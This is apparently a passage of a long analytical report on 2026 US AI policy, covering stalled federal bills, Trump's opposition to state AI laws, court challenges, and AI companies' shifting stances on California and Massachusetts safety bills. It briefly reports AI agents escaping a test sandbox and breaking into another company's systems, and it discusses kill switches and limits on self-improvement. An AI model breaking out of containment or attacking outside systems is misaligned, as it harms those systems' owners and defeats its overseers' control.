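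By June 2026 members of both parties were trying to combine preemption with real duties for companies. The 269-page Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. In September safety advocates and some Democrats still objected to Obernolte and Trahan's bill, mainly because of preemption, although the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing on AI.

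On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders they would accept a law under which the government set binding standards and independent auditors tested models. They also wanted a federal "floor" that left states free to add rules. Newsom made the same demand in a press release two days later.

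Newsom had a practical reason to address Washington that week. He had just signed two laws on outside checks and was about to ask for tougher ones, and Rozen had reported that the Senate draft would stop states from enforcing laws on certain AI risks. Depending on its final wording, the draft could have overridden parts of SB 53 or stopped California from adopting the order's proposals. Any California governor would have wanted to influence that debate, so Newsom's national language is weaker evidence of a presidential campaign than it seems. But he could have made the same case in a letter to the Senate without attacking Trump.

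### Seven weeks before an election

Even a finished bill would have had little time to pass the House. Solender reported on September 15 that the chamber was about to leave for six weeks, until after Election Day. Johnson had signaled that it would take no action on AI before then. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies that day. He warned that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, though none of the five bills in the table would impose a moratorium on development.

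Johnson's opposition and the recess were enough to stop the House bills. A speaker's majority controls which bills reach the floor, so Lieu and Moran needed Johnson's cooperation. Obernolte and Trahan needed it too, and they also faced a split among Democrats over preemption. Members can force a vote by collecting 218 signatures on a discharge petition, but they did not have enough time.

In the Senate, John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, said he did not expect a vote, citing the short schedule and other priorities. Rick Scott of Florida listed unfinished business, including election security and a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner's explanation was that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment".

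Many people thought the summer had provided a crisis that would move Congress to act. Solender points out that crises have produced most of Congress's recent bipartisan laws, such as the infrastructure and semiconductor spending that followed the pandemic. But those laws took months of work, and only ten days passed between Coxon's posts and Newsom's order, so the lack of a law by September 18 is weak evidence of whether Congress would respond. The failure to hold a markup by the end of the month is better evidence of deadlock, because Thune and Klobuchar had worked on AI legislation since the previous Congress.

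The final obstacle was a possible veto by Trump, which Congress could override only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. On September 14, he said that existing law gave the government enough power over AI companies, which Rozen took as a sign that he would not sign new rules. No bill reached him, but the threat of a veto probably affected Republicans anyway. Few would want to defy him just before an election for a bill he would then reject.

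The obstacles therefore fell in different places:

- **Kennedy and Warner** each lost to an objection on the Senate fast track.
- **Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar** failed to agree on a bill, which stopped theirs before the committee stage.
- **Hawley and Blumenthal** had a bill ready but did not get the vote they asked leaders for.
- **The House sponsors** faced a speaker who opposed acting and a chamber about to go home.

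Only the last of these depended heavily on the election calendar. The others could recur in any month.

### State laws in the meantime

Curi cited the National Conference of State Legislatures' count of more than 600 AI bills in 47 states to show that states were filling the gap. But many bills never pass, and the count covers AI in general, from deepfakes to hiring. Far fewer states had enacted safety rules for frontier models. New York, Illinois and California had done so by September, and only Illinois required outside audits. The count is good evidence of demand for regulation, but it greatly overstates how much regulation of frontier models existed.

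The rise of 24 percent in a year also affects the chances of a federal deal. Each new state law makes a deal easier by giving companies more reason to support a national rule, even a fairly strict one, but harder by giving that state's members of Congress another law to protect.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) lists 35 technology bills that Newsom signed in September while Congress stalled, including the two on auditors and verifiers. One of the child safety laws requires outside audits of companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. On September 21 Newsom signed seven bills on the energy and water use of data centers, and on September 30 he signed another 13 on AI, including the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying on AI alone to decide whether to discipline or fire workers.

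By the end of the month Newsom had dealt with data centers and jobs, which the September 18 order's instructions did not cover, so the order reflects only part of his AI platform. He also vetoed several bills that unions supported, including one to restrict replacing mental health workers with AI. He had to act on the Legislature's bills by September 30, so the timing of these signatures is weak evidence of ambition.

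Republicans also pursued action at the state level. Florida, where they hold power, sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, Lau and colleagues reported. That demand is harsher than anything in Newsom's order.

### The closing session and the 2027 Congress

Democrats won control of both houses in the November 3 election. Members then returned for the "lame duck" session, which runs until the new Congress takes over in January. Cruz had said a markup would come no earlier than this session. By early December, Congress had still passed no AI safety law.

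On December 3, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about AI chips. He said he now believed that smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips, PBS News reported. A day later, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the party's wider plans.

The testing bill, both kill switch bills and the Frontier Act will expire if they have not become law when this Congress ends, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats had started preparing before the election. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat floated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan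 select committee on AI if his party won the House.

The change of majority removes some obstacles. Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on, and Cantwell will be able to schedule the markup that Cruz could not. Democrats can also hold hearings and subpoena company documents without the president's approval. A select committee could be useful, because responsibility for AI bills is now divided among committees that oversee commerce, energy, security and the courts. But it could take a year to produce a report while existing committees wait.

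Democrats will need Republican votes in the Senate unless they change the 60-vote rule. Hawley and Kennedy are obvious people to ask because both have sponsored safety bills, but they support different measures, and Kennedy does not want the government to control a kill switch. Democrats will also have to settle their own dispute over preempting state laws. Scott Wiener, for example, will enter the House opposed to a broad override.

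Trump can veto a bill until January 2029. Democrats could attach safety rules to a bill he wants, such as the annual defense bill, as supporters of preemption tried to do with their own proposal in 2025. He would probably ask for preemption in return, and Democrats would then have to decide how much of California's law to give up. If he signed, his own Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and send the auditors, and an administration that opposes regulation could do both slowly. The draft on lawsuits avoids part of that problem, because injured people could go to court without waiting for an agency.

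Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible. A standard that allowed stricter state laws would preserve SB 53 and let California's next governor act on the November recommendations, but one that overrode state laws could undo much of Newsom's AI record before the 2028 primaries begin.

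## The Trump administration's case against AI regulation

Trump's resistance to new AI rules, one of the obstacles in Congress, predates the alarm of summer 2026. Soon after he returned to office in January 2025, he revoked President Joe Biden's executive order on AI oversight. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which targets state AI laws. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump says that the country is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and argues that American companies must be free "to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it.

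Trump objects to state laws in particular. He argues that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate business outside their borders. He also accuses states of forcing developers to build "ideological bias" into their models.

These complaints apply to some laws more than others. A small company that sells hiring software across the country may well face many different rules. But frontier safety laws existed in only three states, and the main duties in California's SB 53 fall on large developers, not start-ups.

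By September 2026, Trump also had an economic boom to protect. AI construction had accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term, according to the Associated Press report *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026). Trump wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" on September 14, the first trading day after Amodei's call for a slowdown. Stocks slipped that day because a slower buildout could reduce demand for chips and building materials.

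Newsom's office had answered the growth argument in December 2025 by claiming that California had 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies. It also said that Bay Area companies had attracted 51 percent of the US funding for AI start-ups recorded by Carta, a financial software company, in the year to mid-2025. Newsom signed SB 53 after that period, so the funding figure does not measure the law's effect. The number of top companies is a little more useful. It was 32 in the September 2026 order, more than eight months after SB 53 took effect, so the law had not caused an exodus.

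The administration also distrusts the people asking for rules. Vice President JD Vance said on September 14 that it felt "a little bit weird" to have so many frontier companies begging for regulation, and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". The worry is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Vance's suspicion is reasonable in general, but it doesn't explain Jacob Coxon's resignation, and it applies poorly to SB 53 because the law puts most of its burden on the largest companies.

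### The December 2025 order, part by part

Trump's order directs federal agencies to sue states, threaten their funding and consider federal standards that could displace state ones. The table shows each instruction and how far the agencies had got. It omits Sections 1, 2 and 9 of the order, which contain the reasons, the general policy and legal provisos. Most of the results come from a June 22 review by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group. A dash means that no result is known.

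| Section | Instruction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9 |
| 4 | Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Not published by June 22 |
| 5(a) | Commerce to deny some broadband money to states with laws on the list | March 11 | No notice published by June 22 |
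| 5(b) | All agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants | None | — |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones | 90 days after the list | Deadline not yet running on June 22 |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers | March 11 | Deadline missed |
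| 8 | White House advisers to draft a law that preempts conflicting state laws | None | Legislative framework issued in March |

The missing list held up other parts of the order. Without it, Commerce could not say which states would lose broadband money, and the communications commission had no deadline to meet. The law firm Baker Botts estimated in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* that about $21 billion was at stake nationwide. States had planned to spend this money, which came from a 2021 broadband program, on things other than building networks.

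Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considered the funding threat the part of the executive order most likely to influence state lawmakers. But his paper *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) also quotes two commentators who pointed out that wealthy states such as California and New York can afford to give up the money. The threat is therefore weakest against the states with some of the strictest frontier laws. It would hurt most in smaller, rural states, many of them run by Trump's party.

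Section 8 exempts some state laws from the proposed federal override, including those on child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own use of AI. Newsom's March 2026 purchasing order and his child safety laws would mostly fall under these exemptions, but SB 53 would not. The exemptions apply only to the draft law for Congress, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law, as Bullock notes.

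A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 by name and blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The version Trump signed names only a Colorado law. Bullock concluded that the administration's targeting of SB 53 had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

### The Colorado case

The administration has challenged Colorado's SB 24-205, which requires companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case two weeks later. According to the law firm Proskauer, in *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

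The department argued that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The law requires companies to prevent unintended disparities by race and sex, but it exempts some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument would be of little use against California's frontier laws, which do not deal with discrimination.

It also differs from the arguments about interstate commerce and federal preemption that Trump listed in the order. The law firm Jenner & Block notes in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's announcement did not mention the new task force, but thinks the intervention could well have resulted from the order.

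After the department stepped in, xAI agreed to wait for Colorado to finish writing its detailed rules before asking the court to suspend the law. In the meantime, Colorado would not enforce the law against xAI, Jenner & Block reported, though no judge had ruled on the constitutional argument. A federal lawsuit could delay a California law in the same way, even if the state eventually won.

### "A STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT"

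On September 14, Trump responded to Amodei's essay with several social media posts, which Boak quotes. "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers," he wrote, adding that only China was happy about it. In another, he said the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one "in spades". As evidence, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

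The conspiracy charge groups together people who disagree with each other. Many opponents of data centers are residents who do not want one nearby, while Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had called for slower AI development, run companies that depend on data centers. The three also made their case in public, and the posts Boak quotes name no conspirators.

The argument for relying on a smart president as the guardrail has some merit, because a president can act faster than Congress and respond to dangers that no law anticipated. But he has to know about a danger first, and AI companies have no federal duty to report one. This guardrail also lasts only as long as the president's term and depends on whom voters choose next.

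On September 22, four days after Newsom's order, Trump argued against AI regulation at the United Nations General Assembly. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He compared warnings about AI to climate change and the Russia investigation, both of which he calls hoaxes (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). But he also said that "we have to be careful".

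People can reasonably doubt Amodei's prediction that a group of AI agents might take over the internet within a year. But the July break-ins were not a "hoax," since OpenAI and Anthropic themselves confirmed them.

### The new name and "superficial solutions"

Trump had tried to rename the technology the previous weekend. *Trump Proposes Renaming Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 94.5 WPTI, reported that he called the term "artificial intelligence" inaccurate and "ineloquent" and asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". "Superior" won at least one of his polls, but at the United Nations he announced "super intelligence" instead, saying that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake".

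This is probably what Newsom was mocking on September 23, when he announced the advisers for his own order. He said the president was "once again focused on superficial solutions", and linked the last two words to a White House post on X. The number in the post's address dates it to September 21. Jira (2026) reported in *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'* that the White House and Trump had polled the public on X and Truth Social about names before his speech, so the post was most likely one of those polls.

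Newsom's description of the renaming is fair, since a new name does not make a model safer. His own order did not require AI companies to do anything either, though it did start work on possible rules.

On September 29, Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that agencies must use the new term in official communications. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

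The name may cause confusion because Trump now uses it for the chatbots people already have, while researchers use almost the same word for the far more capable AI that Bernie Sanders wanted to ban. Existing statutes also keep the old term, so federal law and federal agencies may use different terms for the same products.

### What the administration did about safety

Newsom's phrase "asleep at the wheel" overstates the administration's inaction. In 2026 it took several steps that bear on AI safety:

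- **Legislative framework, March.** The administration issued a National AI Legislative Framework, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* treats as part of its general stance on state regulation. A framework has no legal force unless Congress turns it into a law.
- **Voluntary testing, June.** Trump's order on frontier AI asks companies to let the government evaluate their products before a wider release, but does not require it.
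- **Action against Anthropic.** The Pentagon tried to label the company's models a security risk, and one of its more advanced models was temporarily banned, Boak reported. Trump presented his dealings with Anthropic as proof that he could control AI companies, but they created no rule for other developers.
- **Industry accord, September 29.** Technology executives signed a pact on self-regulation on the day Trump signed the renaming order.

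Trump backed industry self-regulation while promising to keep America's lead over China, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a description of the industry accord as "morally binding". In practice, that means a company can break it without legal consequences.

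The accord is hard to reconcile with what Vance said two weeks earlier. If AI companies are so self-interested that their requests for regulation are a Trojan horse, their promises to regulate themselves deserve at least as much suspicion. A binding rule with an outside check would require less trust in the companies.

Trump opposed binding safety rules for the whole industry, especially state laws, but he accepted voluntary testing, and his administration was willing to restrict a single company. Vance said that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it "smartly". In Boak's summary, the administration had repeatedly played down the risks that AI companies were describing.

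In September, Trump also called for an "AI Force" and began looking for a new AI "czar", the informal title of the White House official who coordinates AI policy. On September 29 he was "very close" to announcing a name.

### David Sacks's role

That search helps settle a disagreement about David Sacks, a technology investor and Newsom's favorite target in the administration. Sacks was Trump's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto when Trump signed the December 2025 order, which made him central to the campaign against state laws. The task force and every agency given instructions had to consult the Special Advisor, who would also help draft the law for Congress. Bullock doubted that Sacks, who was very busy, had enough staff to review every agency's work.

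Newsom's office replied that month that Trump and Sacks were not making policy but "running a con". Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) still called Sacks a "Trump AI adviser" on April 24, 2026. *Gavin Newsom Wants an Emergency Brake on AI. Here's His Plan* (McCormick, 2026) calls him a former White House AI adviser in its account of a December 1 event.

The two descriptions are compatible if Sacks left in between. Trump was looking for a "new" czar by September 21, so Sacks had almost certainly left the job by then. He remained a public critic of AI regulation and dismissed Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture". He may still advise Trump informally.

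### Newsom on China and on trust

At the December 1 Politico conference in San Francisco, Newsom answered the administration's two broadest arguments. On China, he said, "They understand regulation," and dismissed the habit of asking "what about China?" as "bullshit". He also argued that strong regulation helps the industry because it "creates trust", which he called "the coin of the realm" and the one thing Trump does not understand.

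Newsom's answer on China is too simple. Even if Beijing regulates its AI companies strictly, its rules may not slow the development of more capable models. Rules about what a chatbot can say about politics, for instance, would not. Beijing could also relax its rules whenever it thought they were making it lose the race.

A better answer to Trump's argument is that most of California's rules take little time to follow. A developer can publish a safety framework and report an incident without delaying its next model. Outside verifiers would take up more of its staff's time, but they can work while training continues. Trump's argument is much stronger against the cap on recursive self-improvement that California's agency recommended in November. If AI systems that design their successors are about to speed up progress, a cap would slow American companies just when a lead matters most, and California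 cannot impose one on Chinese developers. Amodei accepted a version of this point when he said a slowdown could last no longer than the democracies' lead.

Unsafe development can also set companies back in the race. OpenAI's models attacked another American company, and a bigger incident could disrupt the industry far more than a reporting rule would. The administration's argument about delays from regulation leaves out the delays that an accident could cause.

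Newsom is right that mistrust has become a problem for the industry. Boak reported that many voters oppose new data centers and worry about jobs and their children's education, and Walker wrote that Trump's advisers had warned him that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterms. A blocked data center can delay a company more than an audit would. But verifiers and kill switches do not address electricity bills or layoffs, so Newsom still has to show that his safety rules would win over these voters.

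### Could Washington void California's plans?

Trump's December order does not itself void any state law, as Bullock points out, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress. Federal lawyers have little to attack in Newsom's September order, because it places no duties on companies. SB 53 and whatever the Legislature passes next are more vulnerable. Newsom said on December 1 that at least four legislators had already drafted bills based on the November report, and that his next order would have agencies prepare to carry them out.

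**Interstate commerce** is one ground for a lawsuit. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have concluded that states may not interfere with that trade too much even when Congress has passed no law. In a 2023 case about California's pork rules, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses. California's AI laws do nearly the opposite, because so many of the companies they regulate are in California.

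Opponents of state AI laws prefer a 1970 case about Arizona cantaloupes, in which the court said that a state law can also fail if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But the court distinguished that case from cases about safety laws, where it has long accepted local regulation. Bullock therefore expected the best-known state laws on frontier safety to survive.

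He was writing eleven months before California's agency proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns. If California shut down a model, customers in every other state would lose access, which is a far heavier burden on trade than a reporting rule. The state would also have a much stronger reason for a shutdown than for a reporting rule, if the emergency was real. A law that defined emergencies narrowly and let companies appeal quickly would be easier to defend.

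**Conflict with federal rules** is another ground for challenging state laws, but Trump's opposition to regulation weakens this argument. He has left companies to regulate themselves, so there are few federal AI rules that courts could find override California's. Trump's order asks the Federal Communications Commission to consider filling this gap, but the commission would need authority from Congress to do so.

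Free speech may be a more serious problem for SB 53. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 relies largely on requiring companies to publish and report information, so a First Amendment challenge would target its main requirements. A kill switch requirement would be less vulnerable because it would regulate how a company designs its product rather than what it says.

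Congress has a far simpler route, because it can preempt California's laws without proving that the state did anything unconstitutional. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have preempted state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would cover much of SB 53 and the cap on recursive self-improvement, but it might not cover a power to shut down a model already in use, depending on how courts read "development".

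AI companies can also challenge state laws themselves, as xAI did in Colorado. In December 2025, Bullock knew of no lawsuit claiming that existing federal rules overrode any of the best-known state AI laws. He took this as a sign that the task force would have few good cases to bring.

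## Where the AI companies stood

Elon Musk's xAI went to court to block Colorado's AI law, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly worked with state governments, especially California's. Curi, who saw Newsom's order as a move in the presidential race, also described California as "largely aligned" with the companies it regulates. If that is right, Newsom needed less political courage to issue the order than it might appear.

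Curi gave two reasons: OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the two bills that the order speeds up, and the leading companies were already working toward a kill switch. She linked the word "aligned" to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026), which reports that OpenAI had "successfully influenced" California's and New York's AI transparency laws. Most of the article is about three people OpenAI had hired to work on state policy, including a daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer. It is evidence of one company's influence on one California law, and Anthropic's history with the state's bills is quite different.

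### Two companies and four California bills

In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, according to a news article kept by the Longterm Wiki. Anthropic gave it cautious support. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that a year later Anthropic became the first major developer to endorse SB 53, the milder law that replaced it. The company said it would have preferred federal rules, but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

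OpenAI's record on SB 53 is disputed. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the company among the bill's opponents, alongside the Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, wrote to Newsom urging him not to drive AI start-ups out of California, though AI News noted that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that sponsored the bill, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had tried to weaken it. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. The company may have supported the law once it was in force, but it did not support the bill in 2025.

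Lawmakers amended SB 53 in the industry's favor before passing it. A September 2025 California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, barred local governments from regulating frontier models and kept risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office helped shape the final amendments. Several trade groups still would not support the bill. Wiener's office said SB 53 wrote into law what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already promised voluntarily.

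Attempts to require outside audits followed the same pattern over several years. In its 2026 analysis of SB 813, the California State Assembly found that "despite numerous attempts" the state had never enacted a bill requiring independent audits of AI systems. Earlier versions of SB 53 and three other bills, two on chatbots and one on health care, had each contained an audit requirement. Trade groups had argued in a letter that auditors needed professional standards, credentials and penalties for misconduct, and that hardly any such profession existed. The objection was fair, and SB 813 and AB 1405 were meant to answer it by having the state approve verifiers and keep a registry of auditors.

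TechNet still opposed SB 813, warning that AI developers would face conflicting "best practices" in different states. The state Chamber of Commerce wanted changes, arguing that no seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for every industry. The final law instead gives the work to a state agency, helped by working groups. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared on the Assembly's list of supporters and opponents.

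| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Cautious support | Opposed |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Endorsed it before it passed | Among the opponents; later said it had supported the law |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Supported | Supported |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, 2026) | Endorsed in August | Endorsed on September 9, hours before Newsom signed |
| Massachusetts Senate bill (2026) | Supports evaluations every four months | Supports audits, opposed the evaluations |

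### OpenAI's change of position

In June 2026 Sam Altman went to Washington to argue against making developers get government approval before releasing a model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Lehane, meanwhile, was campaigning state by state. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) describes this as a backup plan after the industry failed to get a friendly federal law. Lehane calls it "reverse federalism", in which large states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can then adopt.

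The plan depends on states keeping their AI laws similar, and OpenAI was worried that they would not. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on July 15, Lehane (2026) warned of "policy creep" and argued that states should not carry out "highly technical reviews", which federal experts with access to classified systems could do better. Six days later, OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

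OpenAI then came under pressure from both parties. On August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a Republican, wrote in a letter on behalf of several states that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure or isolated. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had resisted a year earlier, to require companies to monitor models during training and testing.

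On September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation posts, OpenAI endorsed SB 813, AB 1405 and two other California bills. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, admitted that the company had not previously endorsed some of them and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He also called for mandatory national rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links that call to faster progress and to OpenAI's own agents going rogue.

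OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills. The Legislature had already passed them, so no one could still ask the company to accept a stricter version, and neither bill requires developers to hire anyone. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* emphasized the industry's approval. But OpenAI endorsed the bills only a few hours before Newsom signed them, so its endorsement cannot have influenced his decision much unless the company had told him privately beforehand.

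Lehane gave up part of his July argument by accepting that a state could set up a system for technical assessments, but he wrote that OpenAI would still prefer the federal government to require them. In his order nine days later, Newsom asked how California could require them itself. The order's central proposal therefore went further than anything OpenAI had endorsed.

Anthropic's position had also hardened, but earlier. In 2024 it thought nobody yet knew what kind of outside testing would work. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI exponential*, Amodei wanted frontier models regulated like airplanes, with compulsory testing and regulators able to block or reverse a release. That was a month before the break-ins and three months before Newsom's order.

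Public praise for Newsom is a poor guide to which company was closer to his policies. When he signed his purchasing order in March 2026, OpenAI said it was glad to see him "continuing to lead on AI", while Anthropic and Google declined to comment, according to Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026).

### The shutdown letter

Curi's second reason is based on a letter that OpenAI sent on August 31 to two House Democrats, Greg Casar of Texas and Doris Matsui of California. On August 10, they had asked the company about the July incidents. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) made the reply public on September 2.

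OpenAI told House Democrats that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), the company was working toward procedures that would need no human. OpenAI said its staff at the time had 30 minutes to check whether a safety alert was real. An agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour, so automation would be a real improvement, though it would also lead to more false alarms.

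The company did not hand over the logs of the break-in. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called the company's response "insufficient" the same day and said it revealed "significant security errors", including a badly built sandbox.

On September 18 the leading example of a kill switch was still only a plan. It also differed from Newsom's proposal in who would control it, and a company could build such a tool while opposing state control of it. OpenAI was building its tool for its own use, on its own terms. Newsom asked about a switch that the law would require and an outside verifier would keep checking, and his agency later recommended that the state be able to order its use.

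### Evaluations every four months

The two companies split more clearly over a Massachusetts bill than over any California bill. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* would require a large frontier developer to hire a third party to evaluate its models for each category of catastrophic risk. The evaluation would have to begin within 30 days of each risk report the company publishes, and take place at least every 120 days. The bill would also require audits, with a public summary of the findings, but these audits, like those in Illinois, would check only whether a company kept its promises.

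Anthropic and safety groups backed the Massachusetts bill's AI language, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote to the legislators negotiating the final text on August 18 and 19, saying Massachusetts should copy Illinois. OpenAI's September 9 statement was consistent with that position, because it claimed support for "independent audits" in Massachusetts but did not mention the evaluations. Curi thought OpenAI might change its position in Massachusetts too as alarm grew.

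OpenAI's objection has some substance. Labs release models at irregular intervals, so a fixed 120-day cycle may lead to an evaluation of an old model just before a new one is released. Few outside groups can do this work, and several states with different schedules could take up all their capacity. The argument that state officials lack expertise is weaker here, because the bill gives the testing to a third party. OpenAI had also agreed in September to host outside evaluators, so its remaining objection was mainly to a state making this compulsory.

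### Google, Meta and the investors

Google and Meta gave California less support than the other two companies did. Google opposed SB 1047 and the Massachusetts evaluations, although Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI lab, Google DeepMind, welcomed the direction of Amodei's September essay. Meta also opposed SB 1047, and Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, objected to state regulation of AI in principle. Two of its senior officials warned in 2025 that state AI bills could violate the Constitution by restricting interstate commerce, AI News reported. Trump made the same argument in his December 2025 order. Investors in start-ups have more reason than the biggest labs to fear state laws, because a start-up cannot hire a compliance team for each state. But SB 53's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue,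 so nearly all start-ups are exempt from them.

The companies' divisions extended to campaign spending. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political action committee that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favors a single national framework over separate state laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier safety law and one of the five state lawmakers who on September 3 urged the companies to slow down. Meta set up its own committees, including one for state races in California. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules.

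OpenAI was endorsing state laws while its president, Greg Brockman, helped pay for a campaign against one of their best-known authors. Brockman used his own money, but a legislator deciding whether to trust OpenAI's change of position would reasonably consider his donation.

The money is weak evidence about Newsom, because he had no 2026 race for either side to influence. OpenAI could also apply pressure in California through a ballot measure, since a company that can take its own text to the voters has more bargaining power with the Legislature. In January it joined the advocacy group Common Sense Media in backing an initiative on children's use of chatbots that merged two rival proposals, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

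### Amodei's November plan

On November 30 Amodei set out what he wanted Congress to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through the five principles in turn:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
4. A "speed limit" must keep AI systems from improving themselves without restraint.
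5. Developers must pace the frontier more generally.

The speed limit, the newest part, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting.

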